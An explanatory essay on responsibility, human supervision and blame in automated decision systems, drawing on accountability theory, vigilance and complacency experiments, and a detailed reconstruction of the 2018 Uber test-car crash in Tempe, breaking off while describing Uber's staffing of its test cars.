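# Responsibility, human supervision and incident review in automated decision systems: lessons from self-driving cars and other AI incidents

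## Who decides, who supervises and who answers

An automated decision system is software that makes or carries out decisions a person would otherwise have made. Such software now drives taxis, calculates what people owe to governments, and writes code for other computer systems. Usually one organisation, the developer, builds the system and another, the deployer, puts it to use, though one company may do both. Between them, they decide whether a person will monitor the software, who that person will be, and what they can do when it makes a mistake.

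When software causes harm, the people who chose to let it act, the person who was supervising it and the party that ends up answering for the harm are often different, as they were when an Uber test car killed a pedestrian in Tempe, Arizona, in 2018.

### Accountability and responsibility

Bovens, in *Analysing and Assessing Accountability* (2007), defines accountability as a relation between an actor and a forum in which the actor must explain and justify its conduct, the forum can ask questions and pass judgement, and the actor may face consequences. The forum might be a court, a parliament, an auditor, a professional tribunal or even a journalist. This definition is narrower than the everyday political use of "accountability", which is mostly as a term of praise. Bovens had European public bodies in mind, but the definition fits a car company just as well.

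Under this definition, a company that publishes its crash figures is transparent, but it is accountable only if a particular body can question it about the figures and judge its answers. Accountability also requires the possibility of consequences, which can include a ruined reputation as well as fines, and which can come from somewhere other than the body that judges the answers. An ombudsman, for example, can expose mismanagement but must leave it to parliament to act.

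Several bodies oversee road safety in the United States. The National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) investigates accidents and issues recommendations, but it cannot regulate or punish anyone. The National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA) regulates vehicle safety, collects crash reports and oversees recalls. State licensing bodies, such as California's Department of Motor Vehicles, decide which companies may test or run automated vehicles on their states' roads, and can suspend that permission. A company may therefore have to explain the same crash to several forums, each with its own standards, which Bovens calls the problem of many eyes.

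The word "responsibility" can mean at least four things. Suppose a courier is driving a van that keeps its own lane and speed. She looks down to answer a message from her dispatcher, the software fails to detect a faded lane marking, and the van hits a cyclist.

The courier, the dispatcher and the van's developer all bear causal responsibility, because the crash would not have happened without what each of them did. On the standard view, which Thompson (2017) sets out in *Designing Responsibility*, a person is morally responsible only if they helped to cause the outcome and acted neither in ignorance nor under compulsion. Deliberate or negligent ignorance is no excuse, so a dispatcher who knew that couriers routinely answer messages on the move could not plead that he did not know this courier was doing so. Legal responsibility is whatever a statute or a court attaches to the event, and it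 may fall on the courier's employer even if no manager did anything blameworthy. Job-role responsibility comes with the post, so watching the road was the courier's responsibility even if she was not doing it, and even if no one could have kept it up for a whole shift.

### Levels of automation and four supervising roles

*Taxonomy and Definitions for Terms Related to Driving Automation Systems* (2021), from the engineering standards body SAE International, sets out the six-level scale usually used to describe which driving tasks fall to the person and which to the car. At Level 0 the car offers at most warnings and momentary help, at Level 1 it steers or controls speed, and at Level 2 it does both. At all three levels the person in the driver's seat is still driving, even with feet off the pedals, and must supervise constantly, according to the chart in Autonomous Vehicle Engineering's *SAE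 J3016 Levels of Driving Automation* (2021). SAE reserves the name "driver assistance" for Level 1, but people commonly use it for Level 2 as well, and most of the disputes concern Level 2.

From Level 3 upwards, an automated driving system performs the whole driving task. A Level 3 system works only under set conditions, and the person must drive when the system requests it, according to SAE International's summary chart (2021). A Level 4 system is also limited in where and when it works, but it does not rely on a person to take over. A Level 5 system would work everywhere.

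A level on the SAE International scale applies to whichever feature is engaged at the time, so the same car can operate at Level 2 on a motorway and at Level 0 on a side street. SAE uses "role" to mean the role that the system's design assigns, regardless of what the person actually does. A driver who stops watching the road while cruise control is on, for example, still has the role of driver. The scale therefore specifies what people are expected to do but provides no evidence that they can do it, which has to be studied separately.

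Supervising jobs differ in what the person can see, what they can change and how much time they have to act. A safety driver is an employee or contractor who sits in a test vehicle and must take over when the automated driving system errs. She can see the road and usually a screen showing some of what the system has detected. She can steer and brake, so in principle she has full power to change the outcome. The difficulty is time, because the system may not warn her of its own mistake. She then has only the time between noticing a problem and the impact, and a car at 100 km/h travels about 28 metres every second.

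A customer using a Level 2 system has the same view and controls as a safety driver, and just as little time to react. But he lacks the safety driver's training, and no employer checks whether he is paying attention. He has also paid for a product that appeals because it takes over some of the work. Elish (2019) recounts in *Moral Crumple Zones* that Google's engineers concluded they could not reasonably solve this "handoff problem", in which the car does all the driving except in the hardest moments, and redirected their programme accordingly.

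A remote assistant works away from the vehicle, responding to its requests for help or suggesting a path without steering it. SAE Update (2021) reports that the 2021 revision of the levels added separate definitions for remote assistance and remote driving. The distinction matters for blame because the assistant sees only what the vehicle transmits and can change only the advice the vehicle acts on. The assistant often has more time than a driver, because the vehicle can stop and wait for an answer, but a stopped vehicle may be in the way. An assistant who misreads a camera image may also approve something that a person at the kerb would have refused. Guidance on preparing people for the job is as recent as August 2026, the date of SAE International's *AVSC Best Practice for ADS Remote Assistance Training and Human Factors* (2026), which covers training, qualification and assessment.

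An employee who approves a system's output, such as a debt notice or a change to a program, sees the finished result, sometimes without the data or reasoning behind it. She can accept it, amend it or send it back. She doesn't have to react within seconds to prevent a collision, so her employer decides how much time she has, and an employer who bought the system to save labour has a reason to allow little. In *The responsibility gap* (2004), the philosopher Andreas Matthias discusses software that diagnoses lung cancer in places without a senior pathologist. He considers having an expert verify each diagnosis, but replies that if every machine could have its own expert, nobody would need the machine. That is too strong as a general rule, since checking can be much quicker than doing the work from scratch, but it holds wherever a proper check would take about as long as the original task.

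### Why blame is hard to place

Three accounts of why responsibility is hard to assign recur in writing about automated systems. The oldest is the problem of many hands, which Thompson (1980) named in *Moral Responsibility of Public Officials*, a work about government rather than computers. So many officials contribute in so many ways to a decision that it becomes hard to hold any one of them morally responsible. The usual responses are to blame the person at the top or to blame everybody, and Thompson thought that both distort the idea of responsibility. He preferred to ask what each individual caused, and with what knowledge and freedom.

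Much of that work is rejecting bad excuses. One is "if I hadn't done it, someone else would have". This is often true in a large organisation, but if it excuses the first person, it also excuses every possible replacement, and then nobody is responsible for something that somebody plainly did. "I did not know" is little better as an excuse from senior executives. In his later essay, Thompson argues that an executive is responsible if he should have known that mistakes of that kind were probable, for instance because staff had strong incentives to hurry, even if he did not foresee the particular mistake.

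Even so, Thompson concedes that when every individual has received a fair share of blame, the shares may add up to much less than the harm. He proposes naming people in advance whose job is to look for faults in the organisation's structure and to correct them or recommend corrections. If they neglect this job, everyone will know whom to blame. These overseers must be both independent and well informed, and he admits that these requirements conflict, since inside knowledge tends to come from friends inside. He also criticises reviews that decline on principle to name anyone, as the commission on the attacks of 11 September 2001 did. He thinks this made its review a poorer guide for later decision-makers.

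Some philosophers think the problem is overstated. Braham and van Hees (2009), in *An Anatomy of Moral Responsibility*, argue that others have concluded too quickly that individual responsibility falls short "in principle", and they blame the method of analysis. Thompson also wants to trace individual responsibility further than people usually do, so the two sides disagree less than they seem to. Courts and regulators often avoid the problem by treating the organisation as a single actor. Bovens observes that this spares them from working out which official did what.

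Matthias describes a different obstacle, starting from the principle that people can justly answer only for what they control. With an ordinary machine, he says, the maker transfers control to the user through the operating manual, which specifies what the machine will do. A user who runs the machine as specified accepts responsibility for the results, but if it departs from the specification, responsibility returns to the maker. For example, the owner of a candle is responsible if it burns down a house during normal use, but the manufacturer is responsible if it explodes.

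A machine that learns upsets this division. Matthias imagines a Mars rover that records images of the ground it has crossed and how difficult each stretch was, then uses these records to choose its route. The rover falls into a hole. The operator gave no command that sent it there, and the programmer can reply that the algorithm was sound and that the fatal choice depended on data gathered on Mars. Nobody can directly read what a neural network has learned, because it is stored as numerical weights. A system that keeps learning by trial and error after it enters service cannot work without making mistakes. Matthias concludes that nobody has enough control to deserve the blame, and calls this the responsibility gap. A supervisor cannot always close the gap, because some machines have better information than the person watching them and others act too fast for anyone to follow.

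Matthias's argument for a responsibility gap is strongest for machines that continue to learn in use. A developer that trains a network, freezes it and tests that fixed version before release has far more control than the rover's programmer, although the network is still opaque. Thompson's treatment of ignorance also provides a reply to Matthias. The maker of a learning machine may be unable to predict a particular error in a particular place, but it knows that errors of some kind will occur, and it can fairly be held responsible for where it released the machine and what precautions it took. Matthias partly concedes this in a footnote, where he says that a lift manufacturer might be to blame for failing to advertise the dangers of a lift that learns.

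Madeleine Clare Elish, an anthropologist by training, circulated the third account as a preprint in April 2016 and published it in 2019. It is about who gets blamed after an accident. A car's crumple zone absorbs the force of a crash to protect the driver. Elish argues that in a "moral crumple zone", the person nearest to an automated system takes the moral and legal blame for its failure, despite having had limited control over the system, and this protects the technology's reputation.

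One of her two main examples is the partial meltdown at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant in Pennsylvania in March 1979. A relief valve jammed open and cooling water drained away. Workers had left other valves closed after a routine test two days earlier, and nothing in the control room showed this. The operators had no direct reading of the water level in the steam generator and had to infer it from another tank, which stayed full throughout. They believed there was too much water, so they shut off the emergency pumps, and more than a third of the uranium core melted. Within two weeks the *Los Angeles Times* ran a front-page headline attributing the accident mainly to human error. Elish does not deny that the operators erred, but she argues that the headline left out the people who designed the control room and the managers who kept the reactor running through weeks of trouble with a clogged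 pipe.

The other example is Air France Flight 447, which crashed into the Atlantic in 2009 with 228 people on board. Ice blocked the sensors that measure airspeed, and without a speed reading the flight computers handed control to the pilots and withdrew the protections that normally prevent a stall. One pilot pulled the nose up, when recovery required him to push it down. The angle became so extreme that the computer treated the measurement as invalid and the stall warning stopped. Whenever a pilot correctly lowered the nose, the measurement became valid again and the warning returned. Neither pilot could feel through his control stick what the other was doing. The French investigators listed poor system feedback and training among the causes, along with the crew's responses, but American news coverage concentrated on the crew. Elish adds that, for certification, an autopilot counts as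 working correctly if it gives the pilot a specified time to take control, so when the handover itself is the problem, only the pilot can officially have failed.

Human operators do not always get the blame. In the 1980s the Therac-25, a computerised radiation machine, gave massive overdoses in six known accidents, and the press blamed the computer. Elish suggests that this was partly because the facts emerged slowly, over months of inquiry, and partly because the technicians had no way of knowing that anything was wrong. She therefore expects moral crumple zones mainly after sudden, well-publicised accidents. Two accidents and their press coverage show that the pattern occurs, but not how common it is. Psychologists have since studied that question in experiments on blame.

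The three accounts apply differently to the courier's van. In Thompson's, responsibility is hard to assign because the dispatcher, the developer and the managers each contributed a little. Matthias's gap would exist only if the software had learned its behaviour on the road and nobody could have foreseen that behaviour. Elish would ask whether the police, the newspapers and the company all blamed the courier. All three accounts can be true, and Elish says explicitly that hers describes who fills gaps in accountability, not why they arise. But the proposed remedies differ. Thompson wants named overseers, Matthias wants moral practice and legislation to address cases in which nobody is at fault, and Elish wants certification that covers the person and the machine together.

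In *Unsafe at any AUC*, Kroll, Smart and colleagues (2026) extend Elish's worry to the AI industry. They point out that the way software, staff, incentives and management interact can cause accidents even when every component works as specified. They argue that much current AI safety practice focuses on improving the model and leaves responsibility for safety with front-line developers and the people who use the product. Like Elish, they reason from past disasters, and they do not measure how often this happens.

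## What experiments show about people supervising automation

Psychologists have tested how well people monitor machines since the 1940s, when the Royal Air Force asked for research on lapses of attention during long watches. The results matter for safety drivers, customers who drive Level 2 cars and employees who approve a system's output, because they are all expected to stay ready to correct software that is usually right.

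*Ironies of Automation* (Bainbridge, 1983) explained why people often cannot supervise automation well. Lisanne Bainbridge, a psychologist at University College London, was writing about industrial plants, with some examples from aircraft. She argued that designers tend to see the operator as unreliable and automate as much as they can, leaving the operator with the tasks the designers could not automate. In practice, the operator has to watch the automatic system and take over when it goes wrong, and automation makes people worse at both.

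### Why taking over is harder than operating

An experienced plant operator can move a process to a new level smoothly, with few actions, while a novice overshoots and swings back and forth around the target. Physical skills fade without use, especially fine timing, so an expert who has spent his shifts watching a screen may handle the plant like a novice when he has to take over. By then something has probably gone wrong, so the process needs unusual actions, and he can't easily tell whether an odd reading comes from the fault or from his own clumsy correction.

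Knowledge fades in the same way. People learn how a process behaves by controlling it and seeing the results, and they forget much of what they learn only in a classroom. Bainbridge worried that the automated plants of her day relied on operators who had once run them by hand, and that later operators would lack that experience.

Even a skilled operator needs to know what the process is doing at that moment. Bainbridge noted that manual operators might come into the control room 15 to 30 minutes before taking over, to get a feel for the process. Someone who has to intervene at once must act on very little information.

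A company installs an automatic controller because it does the job better than a person, then asks a person to check its work. If the controller weighs more factors than the person can, and does so faster, the person cannot verify each decision as it happens and can only judge whether the result looks acceptable. That is a weak check if human judgement was too poor for the job in the first place.

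Bainbridge based her argument on other researchers' studies and on plants she knew about. She reported no experiment of her own, so her paper gives reasons to expect trouble but does not measure how much.

### How quickly attention declines

Norman Mackworth published the first systematic measurements of how well people watch for occasional signals in 1948. In his clock test, British military personnel watched a pointer move round a dial in single steps and had to report occasional double steps. Their accuracy fell by about 10 per cent after half an hour, then more gradually over the rest of the two-hour session. They also took longer to respond.

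Bainbridge cited Mackworth when she wrote that even a highly motivated person cannot keep effective visual attention for more than about half an hour on something that rarely changes. His figures don't support a claim that strong, since a person whose accuracy has dropped by a tenth still notices most of the double steps. However, Mackworth's subjects knew that double steps would come during the session. Someone supervising a good automated car may go weeks without seeing a serious failure, and the clock test did not measure attention under those conditions.

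Bainbridge concluded that unlikely faults should be detected by alarms rather than by people, but she recognized that somebody then has to notice when the alarm stops working.

### Complacency and bias

Automation complacency means monitoring an automated system too little, typically because the system rarely fails. *Adaptive Automation and Human Performance* (Parasuraman, Bahri and colleagues, 1992) tested for it in 24 adults using a simple flight simulation. Each person used a joystick to keep a target centred, moved fuel between tanks and supervised software that monitored four gauges. The gauges malfunctioned 16 times every ten minutes. Usually the software showed a red light and fixed the malfunction. When the software missed one, a green "OK" light stayed on, and the person had ten seconds to notice the malfunction and press a key.

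The software's reliability stayed constant for half the participants. For some of them, it caught 14 of the 16 malfunctions in every ten-minute block, and for the others it caught nine. For the remaining participants, it switched between those two levels every ten minutes. The researchers told everyone that the software was imperfect and that they had to catch what it missed, but also to concentrate on the joystick and the fuel.

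The difference between constant and variable reliability was not statistically significant in the first ten minutes, but it was in every later block. After the fourth block, people with variable-reliability software were catching more than 80 per cent of its misses, while people with constant-reliability software were still catching few. The researchers then switched the software off for the last 20 minutes. People used to constant reliability improved, but they still did worse than the others.

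Among people whose software had constant reliability, those who had to catch seven misses every ten minutes did not do significantly better than those who had to catch two. The researchers' explanation is that people judge early on how good a system is and stop revising that judgement if the system behaves consistently.

*Performance consequences of automation-induced 'complacency'* (Parasuraman, Molloy and Singh, 1993) reported two experiments of this kind with 40 people. When the software's reliability was constant, people became substantially worse at detecting failures after about 20 minutes. But when they had nothing to do except watch the gauges, they detected failures very efficiently, whether or not the software's reliability varied. Complacency in these experiments therefore depended on having other work to do. A safety driver whose only task is to watch the road has the easier job,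 but a phone or a message from a dispatcher can give her a second task.

The software in these experiments failed several times in every ten-minute block, which no company would accept in a product. The 1992 report predicts that complacency could still limit performance after a total failure if the software were 99 per cent reliable or better.

Automation bias is the tendency to follow an automated recommendation without checking it against other evidence. It leads people to make errors of omission, missing a problem because the system did not flag it, and errors of commission, acting on wrong advice. *Complacency and bias in human use of automation* (Parasuraman and Manzey, 2010) reviewed the experiments on complacency and automation bias and concluded that attention plays a central role in both.

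In their review, they found complacency in experts as well as novices, and concluded that simple practice does not overcome it. They also found automation bias in both groups, and concluded that training and instructions cannot prevent it. Training may still make such errors less common, but a company cannot assume that a trained supervisor is free of either problem.

### Silent failures in cars

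A driver may have only a second or two to respond to a failure, and the car may give no warning. In *Linking Behaviour and Perception to Evaluate Meaningful Human Control*, George, Suryana and colleagues (2026) tested 24 drivers in a simulator. Every automated run contained one such failure. The car was overtaking slower traffic at a fixed 50 km/h when it steered towards a motorcyclist, as if it had not detected him. The drivers had no pedals, so they could only steer.

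Each driver tried two ways of dividing the steering. In shared control, the driver and the software both applied force to the wheel continuously. In traded control, the software steered alone until the driver pushed hard enough to take over, and it resumed steering after the driver stopped pushing. Drivers reacted sooner under shared control, by 1.33 standard deviations, and the minimum time to collision with the motorcyclist was longer. Keeping a person's hands involved may therefore help. But the researchers defined the driver's first response differently in the two modes, so the difference in reaction time is hard to interpret. They also warned the drivers that the system might cause collisions, and it then failed in all eight automated runs, so these drivers were more prepared than drivers on an ordinary road would be.

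George and colleagues mainly wanted to find a way to measure "meaningful human control", a standard from philosophy with two conditions. The system must respond to the reasons that the relevant people would consider important, and its behaviour must be traceable to at least one person who understands their responsibility for it. After each run, the researchers asked the drivers how much in control and how responsible they had felt, and whether the car had seemed to understand them. They compared the answers with the recorded steering.

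The researchers expected drivers who reacted quickly to feel more in control, but slower reactions went with a stronger feeling of control. Complacency could explain this, since people who feel in control may relax, but it does not explain why drivers both reported more control and reacted faster in the shared mode. The researchers also suggest that a late reaction requires a larger correction, which may make drivers feel more in control. A driver's feeling of control is therefore poor evidence that the driver could have prevented a crash.

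Drivers were also more likely to feel that the car understood their intentions when the software's steering opposed theirs less, although the software was only following a prerecorded path. The number of times they took over did not predict how responsible they felt. Some drivers said they felt more responsible because they distrusted the system. The participants were all aged 23 to 36 and came from the student and research community at Delft University of Technology. George and colleagues present the results as preliminary evidence for their method, not as general findings about drivers.

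Even attentive drivers cannot react to a problem they have not recognised. Xiang, Zhang and Yan (2025), in *Exploring Micro Accidents and Driver Responses in Automated Driving*, collected videos that drivers had posted of automated cars braking sharply, drifting out of lane or making similar errors. They cut 40 of these videos 0.4 seconds before the error and asked licensed drivers online whether anything was about to happen. The drivers foresaw an incident in only 61 of 189 responses. Xiang and colleagues chose 0.4 seconds to allow about 0.2 seconds for perceiving a risk and 0.2 for judging it. They note that a United Nations regulation on lane-keeping systems proposes the same figure. A car at 100 km/h travels about 11 metres in that time.

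These people were watching a short clip on a screen and had nothing to steer, so the result does not measure how drivers perform. They had also been told to judge the risk, which should have made them more alert than someone an hour into a drive. Some clips may have shown no visible sign of trouble, so paying closer attention to them would not have helped. The paper calls the cars Level 3, but it describes the driver as monitoring the system throughout, which corresponds to Level 2 on the SAE scale.

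### Fewer failures and fewer catches

If people monitor less carefully as failures become rarer, better software improves safety by less than the drop in its failure rate suggests. In an example with invented numbers, System A fails 10 times in 10,000 hours, and the person monitoring it catches 80 per cent of the failures, leaving 2 uncaught. System B fails once in 10,000 hours, but the person monitoring it has come to expect it to work and catches only 30 per cent of failures, leaving an average of 0.7 uncaught. The tenfold drop in failures reduces uncaught failures only about threefold.

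System B is still safer than System A. It fails only once in that time, so it would be safer even if nobody monitored it. But a smaller improvement in reliability could lead to more uncaught failures. If a new version of System A failed 5 times instead of 10, but its monitor caught only 50 per cent of failures instead of 80 per cent, then 2.5 failures would go uncaught instead of 2.

The monitor also becomes less useful. In 10,000 hours, a monitor stops 8 failures with System A and an average of 0.3 with System B. A company that still names the monitor as its main safeguard for System B is relying on someone who now prevents very little. The company may not notice, because after a year without failures it can't tell whether the monitor would have caught one.

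### What might help the supervisor

**Monitoring the supervisor.** Cameras and sensors can detect whether a driver's eyes are on the road and her hands are on the wheel, but not whether she has noticed a problem. Bainbridge made the same point about control rooms, where managers made operators keep a written log so that they would stay attentive, but people can write down numbers without taking them in. Drivers can also defeat a simple check. *Opportunities and Challenges of Operating Semi-Autonomous Vehicles* (Mukherjee, Kumar and Cabrera, 2026) cites 103 interviews by Nordhoff and colleagues with users of Tesla's driver assistance, who described the hands-on-wheel check as easy to get round or misunderstand. Gaze monitoring should catch a driver who is looking at her phone, but it is much less effective when she is looking at the road and thinking of something else.

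Mackworth found that people performed better with shorter working periods, breaks and feedback on how they were doing, and, in the short term, with amphetamines. But attention in his test declined within half an hour, and complacency in the flight simulation appeared after about 20 minutes, so cutting a shift from eight hours to six would leave most of the problem in place. Operators would need breaks much more often than that. Frequent rotation also has a drawback, at least in a complex plant, because each new operator needs time to learn what the process is doing.

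If System B had two monitors who each independently caught 30 per cent of failures, the average number of uncaught failures would fall from 0.7 to 0.49. Real colleagues are unlikely to be independent, because both have watched the same system work well and each may expect the other to be watching. Parasuraman and Manzey found that automation bias affects teams as well as individuals. A second person probably adds more if they have a different task or different information.

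**Planted test failures.** If supervisors miss failures because failures are rare, an employer could add artificial ones. Bainbridge thought making the computer fail more often would be a mistake, because the operator would stop trusting it. She cited a 1980 study by Ephrath in which performance was worse with a computer aid, because operators still made the decisions themselves and checking the aid added to their work. In the 1992 flight experiment, people who faced seven failures every ten minutes detected no larger a share than people who faced two. Detection did improve when the automation's reliability changed from one period to the next, even though the average number of failures was no higher. A test scheme might therefore do better to vary the failure rate than to raise it. Planting steering failures in cars on public roads would be unsafe, so drivers would have to face them in a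 simulator or on a closed track.

**Practice.** Bainbridge suggested letting operators run the process by hand briefly each shift, or practise on a simulator if they couldn't. Simulators cannot reproduce faults nobody has thought of, so she wanted training for extreme situations to teach general strategies instead of set responses. In another 1992 experiment, Parasuraman, Bahri and colleagues alternated ten-minute periods of manual and automated control and found no lasting loss of performance when people returned to manual work. This is encouraging for short periods of automation, but the experiment did not test long ones, such as a driver letting the car steer for a year. When asked afterwards about small errors in the automated task, the same people reported noticing 25 to 50 per cent of them, depending on the task.

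**Making failures obvious.** Automatic control can hide a developing fault by compensating for it until it is too large to control. Bainbridge therefore wanted automatic systems to fail obviously, and to raise an alarm when they were making unusual corrections. This requires less of the supervisor than the other measures do, but it works only for failures that the system can detect, so a car that has not detected a motorcyclist cannot warn its driver.

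### When supervision can work

Human supervision is still useful. The monitor in the illustrative example prevents most of System A's failures, and people in the 1993 experiments detected failures very efficiently when they had no other task. Mukherjee and colleagues also describe interviews by Chu and colleagues with 26 safety drivers, who learned to anticipate their cars' errors and often braked, steered or took over early. The cars went wrong often enough for the drivers to learn the pattern, which makes these systems closer to System A than to System B. However, a manufacturer may not learn about a fault that its drivers routinely correct.

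Bainbridge argued that whether a person or the system should shut down a process depends on how quickly the process becomes dangerous. If it can be left for several minutes while the operator works out what is happening, a person can reasonably be in charge of shutting it down. If it fails within seconds and without warning, the response must be automatic. If a reliable automatic response is impossible and the consequences of failure are unacceptable, she thought nobody should build the plant. Where stopping is simple and inexpensive, she recommended automatic shutdown.

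By that test, a driver supervising a car at motorway speed is in a poor position. An employee approving a debt notice is in a much better one, because she can take an hour over it if her employer allows. But time does not remove automation bias. If she can see only the system's recommendation, she has nothing to check it against, and an extra hour will not help much. She also needs the underlying records and enough knowledge to work out the answer herself.

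### How people assign blame

People often blame drivers for crashes in partly automated cars even when the drivers had little ability to prevent them, according to Mukherjee and colleagues, who cite Beckers and colleagues (2022). This finding supports the first half of Elish's idea of the moral crumple zone, that blame falls on the person nearest the system.

The second half of the claim is that blaming this person protects the technology and the organisation behind it. *In the loop, out of sync* (2026), a conference abstract, reports two online experiments relevant to this. The 780 participants read about a hospital where an AI system wrongly gave a patient low priority and the patient died. They rated how responsible the system was, along with the nurse who operated it, the IT staff who designed it and the hospital board that commissioned it.

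In the first experiment, with 260 people, the nurse either had to authorise each decision, could intervene when necessary, or had no control once the system was running. Participants rated her responsibility very similarly in the first two cases, but very differently when she had no control. The responsibility assigned to the IT staff and the board also changed in that case, though by less, while the AI system's rating stayed about the same throughout.

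Regulators and scholars put considerable weight on whether a supervisor must approve every decision or can only intervene, but the distinction apparently matters little to the public. Participants held a nurse about equally responsible in both cases, although the two roles differ greatly in practice. If she must authorise each decision, the system at least brings every case to her attention, whereas if she can only intervene, she has to notice the bad decision herself.

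The second experiment, with 520 people, also varied whether the system met the two conditions for meaningful human control. When the system did not meet them, the ratings of the IT staff and the board changed significantly. The abstract describes this as blame moving higher up the chain of decisions, but the nurse's rating did not fall. The effect was also small, accounting for roughly 2 per cent of the variation in ratings of the IT staff and 3 per cent for the board.

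This only partly supports Elish. As Elish would expect, participants who learned that the system was badly designed did not blame the nurse operating it any less. But they blamed the people above her more, so she did not shield them. The viewers in Xiang and colleagues' study did not concentrate on the driver either. Of their 139 suggestions for avoiding incidents like the ones in the videos, 88 concerned the car and 43 the driver.

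The researchers also told participants in the hospital experiments about the design and the board's part in it, information that most newspaper readers lack. Elish's examples were sudden accidents in which the operator's actions became known at once, while the design faults came out later or received less attention. People may readily blame designers when they know what the designers did, but still blame only the operator in the first week after a crash.

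## The Uber test car in Tempe, 2018

On the evening of 18 March 2018, an Uber test car struck and killed Elaine Herzberg, aged 49, as she pushed her bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona. She was the first person killed by an automated test vehicle. Uber's self-driving division, the Advanced Technologies Group, had fitted the car, a Volvo XC90, with an automated driving system that was still under development. The system was driving at the time, and Rafaela Vasquez, aged 44, was the safety driver.

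The fullest account is the NTSB's *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019). Investigators could reconstruct the crash almost to the tenth of a second from the car's sensor logs, cabin video and Vasquez's phone records.

### The last six seconds

The car was on its second lap of an 11.2-mile test loop and had been driving itself for about 19 minutes. It was travelling at roughly 44 mph (71 km/h), just under the speed limit, on a dry road with street lights. Herzberg was crossing from the central median, moving left to right as seen from the car. The nearest crosswalk was 380 feet (116 metres) away.

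| Seconds before impact | Speed (mph) | Classification of Herzberg | Predicted path and response |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5.6 | 44.3 | Vehicle | None predicted; not in the car's way |
| 5.2 | 44.6 | Unknown object | Stationary |
| 4.2 | 44.8 | Vehicle | Stationary |
| 3.9 | 44.8 | Vehicle | Moving along the next lane |
| 3.8 to 2.7 | 44.7 | Alternates between vehicle and unknown object | Alternates between stationary and moving along the next lane |
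| 2.6 | 44.6 | Bicycle | Stationary |
| 2.5 | 44.6 | Bicycle | Moving along the next lane |
| 1.5 | 43.8 | Unknown object | Stationary, partly in the car's lane; software plans to steer round it |
| 1.2 | 43.2 | Bicycle | In the car's lane, with no room left to steer round; software recognises an emergency and withholds braking for one second |
| 0.2 | 40.5 | Bicycle | The second ends; an alert sounds; software plans a gradual slowdown |
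| 0.02 | 39.0 | | Vasquez turns the wheel, which switches the system off |

The car hit Herzberg at 39 mph (63 km/h), and Vasquez braked 0.7 seconds later. The car had slowed slightly before the impact for a right turn at the next junction, not in response to Herzberg.

The sensors detected her in good time, but the software could not predict her path. It based its predictions on an object's earlier positions and on a goal assigned to each type of object. It predicted that a vehicle or bicycle in a traffic lane would continue along that lane, and it gave an unknown object no goal and treated it as stationary. Whenever the classification changed, the software discarded the earlier positions and started again. Taken together, those positions traced a steady movement across the road and into the car's path.

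The software also did not assign the goal of "crossing the road" to pedestrians away from a crosswalk. It could still have predicted such a crossing from the person's measured speed, but only if it had kept classifying her as a pedestrian, and it never classified her as one.

Uber knew that people crossed roads away from crosswalks. Its cars had driven that route about 50,000 times, and safety drivers told the NTSB that they routinely met pedestrians crossing this way. Uber's training course used motorised dummies to prepare drivers for jaywalkers, but the company had not prepared its software for jaywalking.

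### Why the car did not brake

Uber's software treated a situation as an emergency if avoiding a collision required braking harder than 7 metres per second squared (about 0.7 g) or a very abrupt change in braking. In an emergency it withheld braking for one second, which Uber called "action suppression". During that second the software checked whether the hazard was real and looked for another path, and the safety driver could take over. Uber told the NTSB it was worried about false alarms, which would have made the car brake or swerve violently for no reason. The worry was reasonable. Other vehicles had rear-ended Uber's test cars 25 times in the previous year and a half, though the NTSB did not link those crashes to false alarms.

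If the danger remained after one second, the car braked as hard as its limits allowed, provided that this would prevent the collision. If hard braking would not prevent it, the car only sounded an alert and slowed gradually, even if braking hard would have made the collision less severe. In Tempe the alert came 0.2 seconds before impact, because the car was not designed to warn the driver when the one-second wait began.

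Even without the wait, Uber's limits would have kept the car from braking hard. Braking could increase by no more than 5 metres per second squared each second, so it would have taken 1.4 seconds to reach the permitted maximum, and only 1.2 seconds were left. The tyres and road would have allowed much harder braking, since police tests at the site measured an average of 0.92 g.

The Volvo had factory-installed collision warning and automatic emergency braking, which could detect pedestrians. Uber had arranged for both to switch off whenever its own system was driving. Uber and Volvo explained that their radars used the same frequencies and might misread each other's signals, and that the car's brakes could not prioritize one system's commands over the other's.

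Volvo later ran 20 simulations of the crash with its system switched on, varying Herzberg's walking speed and angle. The car avoided her in 17, mostly because slowing down gave her time to get clear, and hit her at less than 10 mph in the other three. Volvo was testing its own product and assumed perfect sensors. Uber's car had also been travelling at almost exactly 43 mph, the highest speed at which Volvo designed the system to deal with pedestrians. But Thatcham Research, a British testing organisation, staged the crash on a closed course with a dummy pushing a bicycle, and the standard Volvo either avoided the dummy or slowed down considerably before hitting it.

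Uber's design therefore relied on the safety driver alone whenever avoiding a collision required hard braking. She had to notice without any warning that the software had failed, and people supervising automation are worst at catching failures of this kind.

### Could an attentive driver have stopped in time?

The NTSB estimated that an attentive driver would have had 2 to 4 seconds to notice Herzberg and start responding. The car was coming out of a curve beneath an overpass when its sensors first detected her. Drivers on a curve look mainly along their own lane, so the investigators accepted that even a careful driver might have missed her then. The car reached the straight 3.9 seconds before impact, 243 feet (74 metres) from the crash site, just as Herzberg entered the lane to its left. From 44 mph, it needed 2.1 seconds to stop under full braking. By the NTSB's figures, a driver could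 have prevented the crash by braking fully within 1.9 seconds of reaching the straight, or within 3.5 seconds of the first detection. These figures are slightly cautious because they roughly equal the time left minus the stopping time, which doesn't account for the car covering less ground as it brakes.

Vasquez looked down about six seconds before the impact and looked up again about one second before it.

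Four nights later, a police officer drove the same car towards a colleague who stood in the road in dark clothes, holding a bicycle. The officer could see her from 637 feet (194 metres). This shows that the lighting was adequate and nothing blocked the view, but not when an ordinary driver would have noticed Herzberg, since the officer was travelling at 5 mph and knew what to look for.

Marc Green, who has served as an expert witness, criticizes the estimate in *Death By Uber 4*, an essay on his own website. He argues that many or most drivers of ordinary cars would have hit Herzberg because of the poor light, her dark clothes and bicycle, and her approach from the side. He thinks that people supervising a reliable automated car would have done even worse, and concludes that Vasquez's looking away made no difference.

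That conclusion is too strong. The NTSB claimed only that an attentive driver would probably have avoided the crash or reduced its force. Braking even half a second before the impact would have reduced the car's speed. But Green is right that the margin was small. A driver who first saw Herzberg from the straight had less than two seconds to notice her, realise that the car would not react, and brake fully.

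### How Uber organised the job

Uber used to put two people in each test car. One sat in the driver's seat and watched the road, while the other, the "event tagger", sat alongside and noted anything unusual on a laptop. Uber merged the two jobs in September and October 2017, after installing a tablet that made the notes easier to enter. It told investigators that using one person per car allowed it to run more test cars. Vasquez had begun her training as a tagger and switched to working alone on 25 October.

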